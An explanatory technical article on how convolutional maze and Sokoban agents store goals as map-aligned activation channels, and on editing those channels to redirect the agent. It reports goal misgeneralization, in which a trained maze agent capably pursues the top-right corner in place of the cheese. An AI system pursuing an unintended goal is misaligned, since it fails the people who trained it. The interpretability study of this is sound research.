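# Map-aligned goal codes in convolutional maze and Sokoban agents, and how far they can be edited

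## The games, the networks and the basic terms

A neural network can learn to play a simple video game from the picture on the screen and the points it earns. Inside some of these networks, researchers have found numbers that form a map of the game board. A strong value at one place on the map marks the square where the agent (the character the network steers) is heading, or the square from which it is about to push something. When the researchers overwrote a few of these numbers by hand, without retraining the network, the agent often went somewhere else. The evidence comes from three games: a maze with a piece of cheese, a maze with keys and locks (Heist), and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban.

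The two recurring questions in this work are why such edits succeed, even though training never exposed the network to anything like them, and whether they would also work on goals that have no coordinates, as most goals don't.

### Policies and rewards

A game-playing network of this kind computes a *policy*: a function that takes an observation, here a picture of the board, and returns a probability for every available action. The agent draws its next move from those probabilities. In reinforcement learning the network plays a great many games, and a training algorithm keeps adjusting its weights (the stored numbers that determine what it computes) so that moves with better results than expected become more probable. Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, for instance, shift the weights in proportion to

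(g − v) ∇ log π(a)

where π(a) is the probability that the policy gave to the chosen action a, g is the reward that came in from that moment on, with distant rewards counting a little less, and v is the network's own forecast of g. If the move turned out better than the forecast, g − v is positive and the move becomes more likely. Nothing in this rule gives the network a model of the game in which to look ahead, and for that reason the field calls such training *model-free*.

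### Three games

Maze and Heist belong to Procgen, a suite of 16 games that Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues built at OpenAI and described in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019). A program generates each level, so a network cannot rely on memorised move sequences. In most of the games, agents trained on a small set of levels did much worse on new ones, and closing that gap took as many as 10,000 training levels. In every game, the network receives a 64×64-pixel colour image and chooses from the same 15 actions.

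In Maze, the player is a mouse that has to find the only piece of cheese. The mazes range from 3×3 to 25×25 squares and contain no loops, so exactly one direct route connects any two squares. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that 11 of the 15 actions do nothing in Maze. That leaves five distinct choices: moving in one of the four directions or standing still.

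Heist also takes place in a maze, but the prize is a gem behind a network of locks. The locks come in up to three colours, and each opens only with a key of its own colour. The keys are scattered around the level, and those the player holds appear in the top right corner of the screen. An agent therefore has to head for different objects at different times. A master's thesis from the University of Cape Town examined how a maze agent switches between goals in a sequence, and its author summarises the work in *how does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*.

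Sokoban is a puzzle about pushing boxes. The version discussed here has four boxes, four targets and a 10×10 board whose outer squares are all wall, leaving an 8×8 playing area. When the agent steps into a box, the box moves one square in the same direction if the way is clear. The agent cannot pull, so a box in a corner stays there, and the level is lost unless that corner is a target. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) point out that Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems solvable with a reasonable (polynomial) amount of memory. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained on a version in which the agent loses 0.1 points per step, gains 1 for pushing a box onto a target, loses 1 for pushing it off, and gains 10 for finishing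 the level.

### Filters, channels and activations

All the networks in question are convolutional, meaning that they process a picture by sliding small filters over it. Take a 4×4 board on which 1 marks an object and 0 an empty square. Take also a 3×3 filter with a 2 in its centre, a −1 directly above, below, left and right of the centre, and 0 in the corners. Put the centre of the filter on a square, multiply each filter number by the board number beneath it, and add up the products. Squares beyond the edge count as 0. Doing this for all 16 squares gives the right-hand column:

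| Row | Board | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 −1 0 |
| 2 | 0 0 1 0 | 0 −1 2 −1 |
| 3 | 0 0 0 0 | −1 −1 −1 0 |
| 4 | 1 1 0 0 | 1 1 −1 0 |

The object in row 2 stands alone and scores 2. The two objects in row 4 are neighbours, so each lowers the other's score to 1. This filter picks out isolated objects. In a real network, training sets the filter's numbers, which are called weights.

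Each number in the result is an *activation*, a value the network computes while processing one input. The whole 4×4 result is a *channel*. A convolutional layer has many sets of filters and produces one channel from each. Each set of filters in the next layer takes all of those channels as input. For example, one layer about halfway through the maze network has 128 channels of 16×16 activations, for a total of 32,768 activations.

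The 2 in the example is a *peak*, a patch of unusually strong activation. If the lone object moves one square to the left, the peak does too, a property called translation equivariance. A channel like this carries a *map-aligned* (or topographic) code, meaning that the position of the activation in the channel corresponds to a position on the board. The two grids can differ in size. The maze network's 16×16 channels cover a 25×25 board, so matching them requires rescaling.

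### The maze network and its wrong goal

The maze network is one of 15 that Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained for *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) later chose it for close study in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. It has 3.5 million parameters, or weights, and 15 convolutional layers. It sees the whole maze at every step but, as the team explains in its web post, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, has no memory from one step to the next.

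The 15 networks differ in where the cheese was placed during training. For network n, it appeared on a random free square among the top-right n×n squares, and Mini and colleagues mostly studied n = 5. Training ran for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels. Reaching the cheese earned 10 points and ended the episode. Training therefore rewarded going to the cheese and going to the top-right corner almost equally.

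Going to the cheese and going to the corner can require different routes once the cheese can be anywhere in the maze. In some mazes the n = 5 network still takes the mouse to the cheese. In others it takes the mouse past the turning to the cheese and up towards the corner, avoiding walls and dead ends as competently as before. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralization*: an agent earns little reward in a new environment because it still acts capably but appears to optimise a different reward from the intended one. An agent that kept running into walls would show a failure of capability instead.

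They also give a formal version. Let τ be a trajectory, the record of what the agent saw and did. Then define

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R)  and  p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d)

The sum on the left runs over possible reward functions R and weights the probability that an agent pursuing R would produce τ by a prior η(R). The sum on the right does the same over "devices" d, which are policies not optimised for anything. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the reward in the new environment is low and p_agt(τ) is on average larger than p_dev(τ), so that pursuing some goal explains the behaviour better than pursuing none. The researchers computed these sums only for a small gridworld. For the maze they argued from behaviour, and they concede that other objectives might fit the same trajectories. Watching the mouse go to the corner does not show what the network computes on the way there, which is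 one reason to look inside the network.

The idea of a navigation task with a misleading location predates the experiment. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), which rebuilds the maze as "Cheese in the Corner", credits the idea to Hubinger in 2019. More varied training makes agents rely less on location, but how quickly depends on the game. In the platform game CoinRun, the agent learns to run to the right-hand end of the level instead of to the coin. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced this problem. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah and colleagues repeated the CoinRun case and found that scattering coins over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. In the maze, agents kept using location as a stand-in for cheese until the region where cheese was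 placed in training was quite large.

Some agents learned wrong goals that were objects rather than places. Langosco and colleagues trained another maze agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, following colour over shape. In an adaptation of Heist that rewarded only opening chests, the agent learned to collect keys, and it kept collecting them when there were far more keys than chests.

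### The Sokoban network and its thinking time

Guez and colleagues at DeepMind introduced the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), the network that the Sokoban studies use. It is built from ConvLSTMs, a variant of the LSTM. An LSTM is a network that carries a memory from one step to the next, with learned gates that control how much of the memory to keep, how much to add and how much to pass on. In a ConvLSTM, the memory is a stack of channels, and convolutions update it. Each square of the Sokoban board therefore has its own 32 numbers of memory in each layer.

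The standard version, DRC(3,3), stacks three ConvLSTM layers and runs the stack three times before every move. Each run is a *tick*. If i is the encoded picture of the board, s the memory and f one pass through the three layers, the memory after move t is

s_t = f(f(f(s_{t−1}, i_t), i_t), i_t)

with the same weights in every tick. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, count this as nine layers of computation in sequence per move. The filters are 3×3, so one application carries information only to adjacent squares. To speed this up, Guez and colleagues added a shortcut that takes the average and the maximum of each channel and feeds a summary of them to every square at the next tick. A small ordinary network then reads the last layer's output and produces the action probabilities and the reward forecast.

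Training was model-free throughout. After a billion steps, DRC(3,3) failed on only 1% of the ordinary test levels. Later groups trained their own copies. Bush and colleagues used 250 million steps, and Taufeeque and colleagues used two billion for their 2024 copy, which has 1.29 million parameters.

The DRC's response to extra time made people suspect that it plans. After training, Guez and colleagues forced the agent to stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, so that the network could keep computing while the board stayed the same. The share of medium-difficulty levels it solved rose by about 5%. A plain LSTM without convolutions had no comparable gain. Taufeeque and colleagues reproduced the result in their 2024 paper, with a gain of 4.7% from six such "thinking steps" and a larger gain on levels with long solutions.

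Their plain-language account, *Pacing Outside the Box* (2024), reports that on levels the network fails without thinking steps but solves with six, the extra steps lead the agent to place its first three boxes later and the fourth sooner, as if it no longer went for the easy points first. Without added thinking steps, the agent sometimes walks in circles early in a level. When the researchers gave the network as many thinking steps as the circle would have lasted, 82% of the circles disappeared.

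This behaviour suggests planning, and Guez and colleagues defined planning by it. Bush and colleagues did not, because a complicated set of learned rules of thumb might also perform better with more computation. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the thinking time a level needs does not track the number of positions that A*, a textbook search algorithm, examines to solve it. The DRC is therefore probably not doing that kind of search.

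### Changing activations to test an explanation

In an *intervention* on activations, the researcher runs the network on an observation, stops at a chosen layer, replaces some of that layer's activations, and lets the remaining layers compute from the new values. The weights don't change. *Ablation* sets activations to zero or to their average. *Resampling* replaces them with values the same network computed on a different input, such as another maze. *Retargeting* is an intervention intended to send the agent to a place or object the researcher chooses.

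The 4×4 example shows why it is odd that this works. Suppose someone writes a 2 into the top-left corner of the result to fake a lone object there. A real object would also put a −1 on the square to its right and on the square below, but the fake leaves both at 0. No board could produce the edited channel, yet the later layers still have to process it.

A common tool for finding information in a network is the *linear probe*, a simple linear classifier trained to predict some fact, such as the direction in which a box will move, from the activations. A probe can succeed even if the network doesn't use that information, so interventions are needed to test whether it does. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore call a plan "causally represented" only if a simple model can decode it from the network's state and changing that state changes the agent's later actions in the way the model predicts.

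Taufeeque and colleagues' probe for the next box reached an F1 score of 74 out of 100 (F1 combines the share of a probe's positive predictions that are correct with the share of true cases it finds). But when they altered the activations so that this probe gave a different answer, the agent's action changed to match in only 5.5% of cases. A low figure is harder to interpret than a high one, because the network may ignore the information or the edit may have been a poor one. They report that strong edits can reduce the agent to random moves, that weak ones may do nothing, and that editing a single square can leave contradictory activations on the others.

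## How a convolutional network keeps its activations lined up with the board

Writing a large number into the top-left of a channel can send an agent to the top-left of the board only if the two places correspond. In the maze and Sokoban networks, much of this correspondence results from convolution itself, because a filter applies the same weights everywhere. Pooling, the edges of the array and the final dense layers all weaken it.

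### Why a shifted board gives a shifted channel

Take a single row of numbers x and a filter f that reaches k places to either side. The output at place t is

y[t] = Σ_j f[j] · x[t − j], with j running from −k to k.

Now slide the row s places to the right, so that the new row is x′[t] = x[t − s]. The same filter gives

y′[t] = Σ_j f[j] · x′[t − j] = Σ_j f[j] · x[t − s − j] = y[t − s],

which is the old output, also s places to the right. This works because f[j] does not depend on t. In two dimensions the argument is the same, with one shift for the rows and one for the columns.

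Several other common operations also preserve equivariance. A ReLU, which replaces negative activations with zero, acts on each activation separately. Adding two channels position by position preserves equivariance too, as do the pooled summaries in the DRC, because every square receives the same numbers. A stack of such layers is therefore equivariant.

Equivariance differs from *invariance*, where the output stays the same when the input shifts. Invariance suits an image classifier, which should usually report a cat wherever it sits in the image, but a maze agent has to keep track of where the cheese is. Equivariance guarantees only that the activation peak moves with the cheese, not that it lies on top of it.

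### What pooling does

Networks often shrink their arrays as they go, which saves computation. Max-pooling with a stride of 2, for example, keeps the larger of each pair of neighbouring values, then moves two places. *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (Zhang, 2019) gives an example of how shifting the input can erase a pattern from the output. The row 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 pools to 0 1 0 1. If the row shifts by one place, with the value that falls off one end re-entering at the other, it pools to 1 1 1 1.

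Max pooling with stride 2 can misalign the output with the input because it discards every second result, and which results survive depends on where the pattern lies. If the network kept the maximum at every position, the output would still shift with the input. In Zhang's example, shifting the input by two positions keeps the output aligned, because it becomes 1 0 1 0, which is the original output moved by one. Only even shifts survive exactly after one pooling of stride 2, and only multiples of four after two.

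Zhang checked this in VGG, an image classifier with five such poolings, using images that wrapped around at the edges. Every layer before the first pooling was exactly equivariant, and each pooling doubled the smallest shift for which exact equivariance held. *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018) likewise argues that in deep networks with many subsampling steps, only very special translations leave the result intact.

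For other shifts, the size of the loss varies. Blurring the row in Zhang's example before discarding half of it gives 0.5 1 0.5 1 for the original and 0.75 throughout for the shifted version, which are much closer together than the results without blurring. Pooling therefore distorts a broad, smooth peak less than a single sharp one. Pooling also moves information only within its small window, so it may distort a peak or shift it by one place, but it cannot move it across the board.

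### Edges and dense layers

Zero padding means counting squares beyond the edge as 0, as in the earlier 4×4 example. If a channel that is 1 everywhere passes through a 3×3 filter whose weights are all 1, the result is 9 in the interior, 6 along the sides and 4 in the corners. The padding alone has therefore marked the border. Each further 3×3 layer can carry that mark one square further in.

Kayhan and van Gemert (2020), in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, showed that convolutional networks can use the image border to detect absolute position, even from far away. They placed the same image patch in either the top-left or the bottom-right of a black picture and trained a network with one 5×5 filter to tell the two cases apart. It did so perfectly, even though its last step took the maximum over the whole channel and so discarded position. When they added black borders to move the patch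 away from the edge, ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, still succeeded at 128 pixels, which is farther than any pixel in an ordinary 224-pixel image is from its nearest edge (at most 112). *Position, Padding and Predictions* (2021) also identifies zero padding as a key source of information about absolute position.

In these tests, networks with random, frozen filters could classify the position only fairly close to the edge. Networks with filters trained on ordinary photographs could do so further in, and networks trained on the task itself could do so furthest in. So training can teach a convolutional network to respond differently at different positions when that lowers its error. The same piece of cheese may give somewhat different activations beside the border and in the middle of a maze. The DRC's input marks the edge directly, with an extra channel that has 1s along the boundary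 and 0s inside.

Dense layers allow much larger differences between places. Both the maze network and the DRC flatten their last channels into a list and feed it to a layer that has separate weights for each entry. In the DRC, the list has 10 × 10 × 32 = 3,200 activations and the dense layer has 256 units, so the layer has about 819,000 weights, nearly two-thirds of the network's total. The design doesn't require the weights for one square to resemble those for another.

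Some evidence suggests that this freedom hurts game-playing agents. *Impoola* (Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues, 2025) replaced the flattening step in Impala-CNN, a 15-layer convolutional network, with an average over each channel. Performance on Procgen improved, particularly on unfamiliar levels, and the gains were largest in games where the view does not follow the agent. The researchers suspect that lower sensitivity to translation explains much of the improvement. They did not look for goal codes, so their results are only indirect evidence about them.

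### The maze: 25 squares onto 16 activations

The maze network has a similar design. Two max-pooling steps reduce its 64-pixel-wide input to 32 and then 16 positions a side before the layer that Mini and colleagues studied. Away from the edges, shifting the picture by four pixels would shift a channel's activations by exactly one position.

Objects in the game, however, move by squares. Each of the 25 squares along a side is 64 ÷ 25 = 2.56 pixels wide, so moving the cheese one square shifts it 2.56 pixels. Exact equivariance requires a shift by a multiple of four pixels. The smallest whole number of squares that gives one is 25, the full width of the board, so no move the cheese can make qualifies. Even the picture of the cheese one square over cannot be an exact shifted copy, because 2.56 is not a whole number of pixels. The alignment in the maze network is therefore approximate at every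 step, but it is good enough that the peak in a few channels visibly follows the cheese.

Mini and colleagues match the two grids by linear scaling. One activation spans 25 ÷ 16 ≈ 1.56 board squares a side. To find the activation for a board square, number the rows and columns from 0 at the top left, take the centre of the square, multiply by 16/25 = 0.64 and round down. The square in row 6, column 17 has its centre at 6.5 and 17.5, which gives 4.16 and 11.2, so its activation is in row 4, column 11. The columns around it work out as follows:

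| Board column | Centre × 0.64 | Array column |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 10.56 | 10 |
| 17 | 11.20 | 11 |
| 18 | 11.84 | 11 |
| 19 | 12.48 | 12 |

Board columns 17 and 18 both map to array column 11, and board rows 6 and 7 both map to array row 4, so the activation at (4, 11) covers four board squares. Of the array's 256 activations, 81 cover four squares, 126 cover two, and 49 cover one.

Squares that share an activation always touch at a side or a corner, so the ambiguity is small relative to the maze. It can still matter at a junction, where the squares above and to the right touch at a corner and may share an activation, even though the agent needs different moves to reach them.

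For smaller mazes, this conversion has to use the position on the full board, because the game centers the maze on the 25×25 board and fills the rest with wall. A 13×13 maze starts at board column 6, so its column 2 is board column 8, which belongs to array column 5. Scaling by the maze's own width would wrongly give array column 3.

Neighboring activations are 1.56 squares apart, but a much larger area of the picture affects each one. A single pixel in the middle of the picture can influence a 10×10 block of activations at this layer, which corresponds to almost 16 board squares a side. Convolution alone would therefore allow a channel that always peaked, say, three squares to the left of the cheese.

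### Sokoban: the right size, but shifted

The DRC avoids the scaling problem because it receives an image with one pixel per square and keeps the board's 10×10 layout in every channel of every layer. When a box moves one square, its image shifts by one position, and no stride disrupts this alignment.

Taufeeque and colleagues plotted the channels over the levels and found that many of the patterns sat slightly off the squares they described. To measure the shifts, they used linear regression to predict each channel's activations from 17 features of the squares. Five features described the current board: the agent, floor, boxes on targets, boxes off targets and empty targets. The other twelve described the future, with three for each of the four directions: whether a box would later leave the square that way, whether the agent would, and whether that direction was the agent's next move. They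 shifted these features by −2 to 2 rows and columns, fitted the regression for each shift, and kept the shift with the smallest error.

Of the 96 channels, 71 had a shift. All but two of these were shifted one square up, one left, or both. One of the others was shifted one square down, and the other two up and one left. At the best shift, the predictions correlated with the activations at about 0.66 on average for channels that mark box moves and about 0.40 for channels the researchers could not label. The evidence for the unlabeled channels' shifts is therefore weaker, though the researchers also checked all 96 channels by eye.

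The encoder, which processes the picture first, may explain the direction of the shifts. It has two layers of 4×4 filters. A filter with an even width has no central square, so its output must sit half a square off the middle of the area it covers. Over two such layers in a row, these offsets can add up to a full square.

A shifted channel is still map-aligned, because the shift is the same wherever you look in the channel. Three of the channels that mark planned box pushes show what this means for the board square in row 4, column 6:

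| Channel | Marks a box that will move | Shift | Place of the mark for square (4, 6) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Second layer, channel 17 | down | none | (4, 6) |
| First layer, channel 13 | up | one up | (3, 6) |
| First layer, channel 24 | up, further in the future | one up, one left | (3, 5) |

A later filter can undo such a shift by placing its weight one square off centre, so the shift does not harm the network. It does matter to a researcher who wants to edit the plan, because writing a large value at (4, 6) in channel 13 of the first layer marks a push from (5, 6).

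The shifts don't push any marks off the edge of the board. A shift of one square moves a mark no further than the outer ring of wall. The channel shifted by two rows marks squares from which the agent will move up, and the agent can't move up from the top row of the playing area, so this channel has no marks there.

Some shifts between channels do carry meaning. In the second layer, channel 17 marks downward box pushes and channel 18 marks downward agent moves. The agent has to stand on the square above a box to push it down, so the weights that copy the plan from channel 17 to channel 18 move each mark one square up.

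### What a usable map needs

Suppose a researcher wants to mark any square in a channel and have the agent treat it as the goal. Three separate conditions have to hold:

1. Position matches position. A fixed rule, such as a rescaling or a constant shift, links places in the channel to places on the board.
2. The activation means the same thing everywhere. If a high value stands for cheese in one place, it stands for cheese in the others.
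3. Later layers read the activation the same way everywhere, so that a peak attracts the agent wherever it lies.

A network can meet one of these conditions without the others. Four DRC channels, one for each direction, take high values on every square at once just before the agent moves, so position within them carries no information. In other channels, the meaning of an activation varies from place to place. Taufeeque and colleagues' informal notes describe a channel whose values on the outer walls rise steadily as the level goes on, like a step count. In another, a single square near the edge seems to track either elapsed time or the network's predicted reward. The outer walls never hold a box or the agent, which may leave those squares free to carry other information.

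Each condition needs its own test. Moving the cheese and watching the activation peak move with it shows that positions match. Resampling a channel from a different maze with its cheese in the same place helps show whether the activations represent the cheese or something else nearby. Testing whether the later layers treat all places alike requires editing one square after another and comparing what the agent does.

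A network could store a goal as two numbers, a row and a column, instead of as a map, and it would then need quite different edits. The square in row 6, column 17 would be one activation of 6 and another of 17. A dense layer could compute the column from a map by multiplying each activation by its column number and adding the results. A lone peak of height 1 in column 17 would give 17, but a peak of height 2 there would give 34, which is off the board. Two peaks of height 1, in columns 4 and 20, would give 24, the far-right column, which contains no peak. A map keeps a goal's strength separate from its position and can hold two goals at once. It also suits small filters, because a 3×3 filter can combine a peak with the walls around it directly, whereas two coordinates would first have to be converted back into a position on the board.

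A code for "up" or "right" is even simpler, but it doesn't specify a destination. Forcing it on would move the agent only until the corridor turned, so the researcher would have to change the edit at every bend. The DRC's path channels combine the two kinds of code, with the channel giving the direction and the activation's position giving the square.

### What the design supplies and what training must add

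Convolution keeps activations at least approximately aligned with positions on the board, and it applies the same filters across the board. Even in a network with random weights, the channels would shift with the board, but they would not mark anything useful. Training has to produce a channel that responds to the goal, and later layers that turn a peak in that channel into moves towards the goal.

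Designers can build in more of this, as Tamar and colleagues did in 2016 with *value iteration networks*. Value iteration is a textbook planning method that stores an estimate of future reward for each state and repeatedly updates it to the highest total reward that any available move offers. On a grid, a move usually leads to a neighbouring square, so a small filter can update all squares at once, using one channel per move and taking the maximum across channels. Tamar and colleagues put this loop inside a network, which then chose its action from the values at the agent's position. The maze network and the DRC contain no such module.

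In the DRC, the trained convolutional part leaves little for the dense layer to do. The four channels that fill with a single value carry the next move to every square, so the dense layer can read it from any of them. Taufeeque and colleagues showed in 2024 that a probe with just 135 parameters could replace the dense stage, which has about 800,000, and still pick the same action 77.9% of the time. A probe that small cannot give each of the 3,200 activations its own weight. With the probe in place, the convolutional part also worked on boards two to three times the area of the 10×10 boards it had trained on, which the original dense layer could not accept. These results are good evidence that the convolutional part of the DRC treats squares much alike.

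Training pushed the maze network less strongly toward uniform weights. The cheese was always in the maze's top-right corner during training, and smaller mazes sit in the middle of the board, so the cheese never appeared in the ten leftmost columns or the ten bottom rows. The convolutional layers can still respond to cheese there because they reuse filters trained on other parts of the board. But training never adjusted the dense layer to activation peaks caused by cheese in those columns and rows, which may be one reason the agent is harder to redirect to some squares than to others.

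## Channels that mark where the cheese is

Mini and colleagues discovered the maze network's goal map while trying a cruder edit. They had recorded how a whole layer's activations change when the cheese is removed from a maze, and found that subtracting this difference made the agent mostly ignore cheese. Peli Grietzer, a member of the team, then looked through the affected channels one by one on a display that updated whenever someone edited the maze. Channel 55 had positive activations where the cheese was and negative ones elsewhere. Moving the cheese left moved the positive patch left too.

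The network consists mainly of three "IMPALA blocks", named after the 2018 training system they come from. Each block contains a convolution, a max-pooling step and two smaller residual blocks. A residual block passes its input through two convolutions, with a ReLU before each, and adds the result to the input. Channel 55 is in the layer described earlier, which has 128 channels and 32,768 activations. That layer comes just after the first residual block of the second IMPALA block, following eight of the network's 15 convolutions.

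Because the layer ends with an addition and not a ReLU, its activations can be negative. In channel 55, the patch on the cheese normally reaches about 0.6, and the rest of the channel is around −0.2. The next residual block starts with a ReLU, so only the patch reaches its convolutions. The negative values can still reach the third IMPALA block through the skip connection.

As a first check, Grietzer set channel 55 to zero in dozens of mazes. This reliably weakened the agent's attraction to the cheese, but only slightly, and the rest of its behaviour stayed the same. The effect would be slight if other channels carried the same information. Mini and colleagues inspected all 128 channels by eye and picked out eleven in which a patch followed the cheese: 7, 8, 42, 44, 55, 77, 82, 88, 89, 99 and 113.

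Looking at the channels can't show whether the patch also varies with nearby walls or the mouse's position, or whether later layers use it.

### Swapping channels between mazes

To test both points, the team proposed that the eleven channels depend on nothing but the position of the cheese in the picture. Let x be the picture, c the position of the cheese, f(c) the eleven channels, g(x) the other 117, and F everything the network does after this layer. The hypothesis is then

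action probabilities = F(f(c), g(x))

The test is a form of *causal scrubbing*, a method that Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022. It randomises whatever a hypothesis treats as irrelevant and checks whether the behaviour survives. Here, that means everything about the maze except the position of the cheese:

1. Take a maze A and generate a random maze B with its cheese at the same place in the picture. The walls will differ.
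2. Run the network on B and record the eleven channels, which hold 11 × 256 = 2,816 activations.
3. Run the network on A, stop at the chosen layer, and overwrite those 2,816 activations with the ones from B. The other 117 channels keep their values from A.
4. Let the remaining layers finish, and compare the action probabilities with the ones the network gives without the swap. Do the same for every square on which the mouse could stand.

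If the hypothesis is right, f(c) is the same in both mazes and the swap changes nothing. If maze B instead has its cheese at a different position c′, the later layers receive f(c′) together with g(x), and the agent should act as if the cheese were at c′. But if some of the other 117 channels also mark the cheese, they still mark it at c, and the later layers get two conflicting positions.

One advantage of resampling over setting values by hand is that the network produced every value in the swapped channels. Only the combination is artificial, because 11 channels come from one maze and 117 from another.

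In the mazes that Mini and colleagues plotted, swapping in channels from a maze with the cheese in the same place left the agent's preferred moves almost unchanged. They also show examples with channels from a maze where the cheese was elsewhere, in either the top-right or the bottom-right corner. When that cheese was in the top right, the mouse went there. When it was in the bottom right, the mouse still mostly went to the top right, which the team attributes to the agent's usual neglect of cheese far from where it appeared in training.

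These pictures are weaker evidence than they look, because an agent that can't find any cheese also tends to head for the top right. Both outcomes could occur if the swap hid the real cheese and the new patch had no effect. In a maze from the team's web post, swapping only four channels (42, 55, 77 and 88) turned the agent's preferred moves towards the new location, which is better evidence that the later layers use the position of the patch. The hand edits to channel 55 are stronger evidence still, because they can draw the mouse to squares well away from the corner.

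### Changes at the junction

In many mazes, the routes to the cheese and to the top-right corner start out the same and then split at what Mini and colleagues call the *decision square*. They found that, across 200 mazes, a swap changed the agent's most likely action there in 40% of cases when maze B had its cheese elsewhere, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place.

If each maze counts once, the comparison is 80 mazes against 22, a gap far too large to be chance, so the position of the cheese in maze B clearly matters. But the hypothesis predicts a figure near zero for the matched mazes, and the observed figure is 11%. The team concludes that the eleven channels also weakly influence the agent through something other than the position of the cheese.

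Two other things may contribute to the 11%. The most likely action is a sensitive measure, because a tiny disturbance can change it when the agent is split 51 to 49 between two corridors. Any swap might also disturb the network a little, since it mixes activations from two mazes. Swapping eleven random channels would show how many changes come from the mixing alone, but the team ran that control only with a different measure.

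The 40% is also hard to judge, because it could not have reached 100% even if the channels marked the cheese perfectly. Sometimes the new location lies down the same corridor as the old one. Sometimes the agent would have ignored the cheese anyway. It reached the cheese in only about 71% of the mazes with a decision square that the team used for its behavioural statistics. It would be better to compare the 40% with how often the action changes when someone moves the actual cheese from c to c′ without editing the activations. Without that number, 40% could be most of the possible effect or only half of it.

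### Changes averaged over the maze

For the other measure, the team computed the action probabilities on every open square of the first 30 mazes, with and without a swap. They took the total-variation distance between the two, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability, and averaged it over the squares. If a swap changes the agent's probability of going up from 0.7 to 0.6 and of going right from 0.3 to 0.4, the distance on that square is 0.1, or 10%. This time they included a control of eleven channels drawn at random from the other 117.

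| Channels swapped | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The eleven cheese channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven random channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The cheese's location in maze B made almost no difference for the random channels, but for the cheese channels the change was about 1.4 times as large when the cheese was in a random place. This part of the result fits the hypothesis.

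The 0.88% doesn't fit the hypothesis that the eleven channels depend only on the position of the cheese. If they did, it should be the smallest number in the table, but it is larger than both figures for the random channels. It is also 70% of the 1.26%, so by this measure most of the effect of swapping the cheese channels remains when the cheese stays in the same place. Mini and colleagues say the results are somewhat weaker than they would expect if the hypothesis were entirely accurate, and they offer two reasons.

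One is selection bias. They may have picked channels that have a large influence on the agent in general, so that any swap involving them does more. In a footnote to the web post, they compare channel 55 with channel 52, which they chose at random:

| Channel swapped | Cheese in the same place | Cheese elsewhere |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 55 | 0.18% | 0.31% |
| 52 | 0.06% | 0.06% |

Channel 55 does have more influence than channel 52 wherever the cheese is, but one comparison channel is weak evidence. The explanation also accounts only for why the cheese channels score higher than the random ones, not for why they score above zero. Swapping in identical values can't change anything, however influential the channel is, so the values must have differed between two mazes with the cheese in the same place, and the later layers must have responded to the difference.

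The other reason is the averaging, where the team has a stronger case. Suppose a maze has 100 open squares. One swap moves 80% of the probability from "right" to "up" at a single junction and leaves the other 99 squares alone. Another swap moves 0.8% of the probability on every square. Both average 0.8%, but the first sends the mouse to a different part of the maze and the second hardly affects its route. Most squares are in corridors with only one sensible way to go, so including them in the average dilutes changes at the junctions. A commenter on the web post suggested weighting each square by how often the agent would stand on it. The decision-square test partly does this by measuring only the junction that matters most, and it shows a much wider gap.

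The two tests have different weaknesses, since one lacks a control and the other mixes the important squares with many unimportant ones. Together they are good evidence that the position of the cheese is a large part of what these channels contribute at junctions. The stricter hypothesis that they contribute nothing else is false in this network. The channels probably also carry some information about the walls or the mouse, but neither test identifies it.

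### Are there eleven?

Mini and colleagues identified the eleven channels by looking at plots. They gave no numerical threshold for how closely a patch had to follow the cheese, so someone else might have counted nine or fourteen. One could instead score all 128 channels over many mazes, for example by how well the cheese's position predicts the activations, much as Taufeeque and colleagues later did for the Sokoban network.

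The eleven channels also differ from one another. The team used only seven of them (8, 55, 77, 82, 88, 89 and 113), which it called the "effective channels", for one of its sets of hand edits. Channel 42, which is not among the seven, seems to influence the agent only in certain parts of the maze. Mini and colleagues compared it with channel 55 using integrated gradients, a method that estimates how much each activation contributes to an output, and found signs that the later layers use the two differently. In a reply to a commenter, the team suggested that each channel encourages the agent to pursue the cheese under slightly different conditions.

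Inspection by eye can also miss channels, because a network could store the cheese's position as a small difference spread over many channels, none of which shows a bright patch on the cheese. Mini and colleagues believe that further circuits track the cheese, because putting the real cheese on a square drew the agent there more strongly than editing all eleven channels did.

The edit may have fallen short because it was crude rather than because it left out other channels. It set one activation per channel to the same fixed value, which isn't what real cheese does to those channels. Resampling could settle the matter. This would mean giving all eleven channels their activations for real cheese at c′, leaving the cheese itself at c, and comparing the agent's behavior with its behavior in a maze where the cheese is at c′. If a gap remained, the rest of the layer would have to be carrying some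 of the information. The weak effect of zeroing channel 55 doesn't resolve the question, since the other ten channels might have compensated.

### Later work on the same network

A student project from July 2023, *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, studied the last layer before the network flattens its activations into a list. It first compared two mazes that differ by one piece of wall, so the mouse has to go up to reach the cheese in one and right in the other. Channel 121 of that layer differed strongly between them. Its sum over all positions was high when the path to the cheese led up, and the sum for channel 73 was high when the path led right. The author found no spatial pattern in channel 121 except that its high values lay near the mouse.

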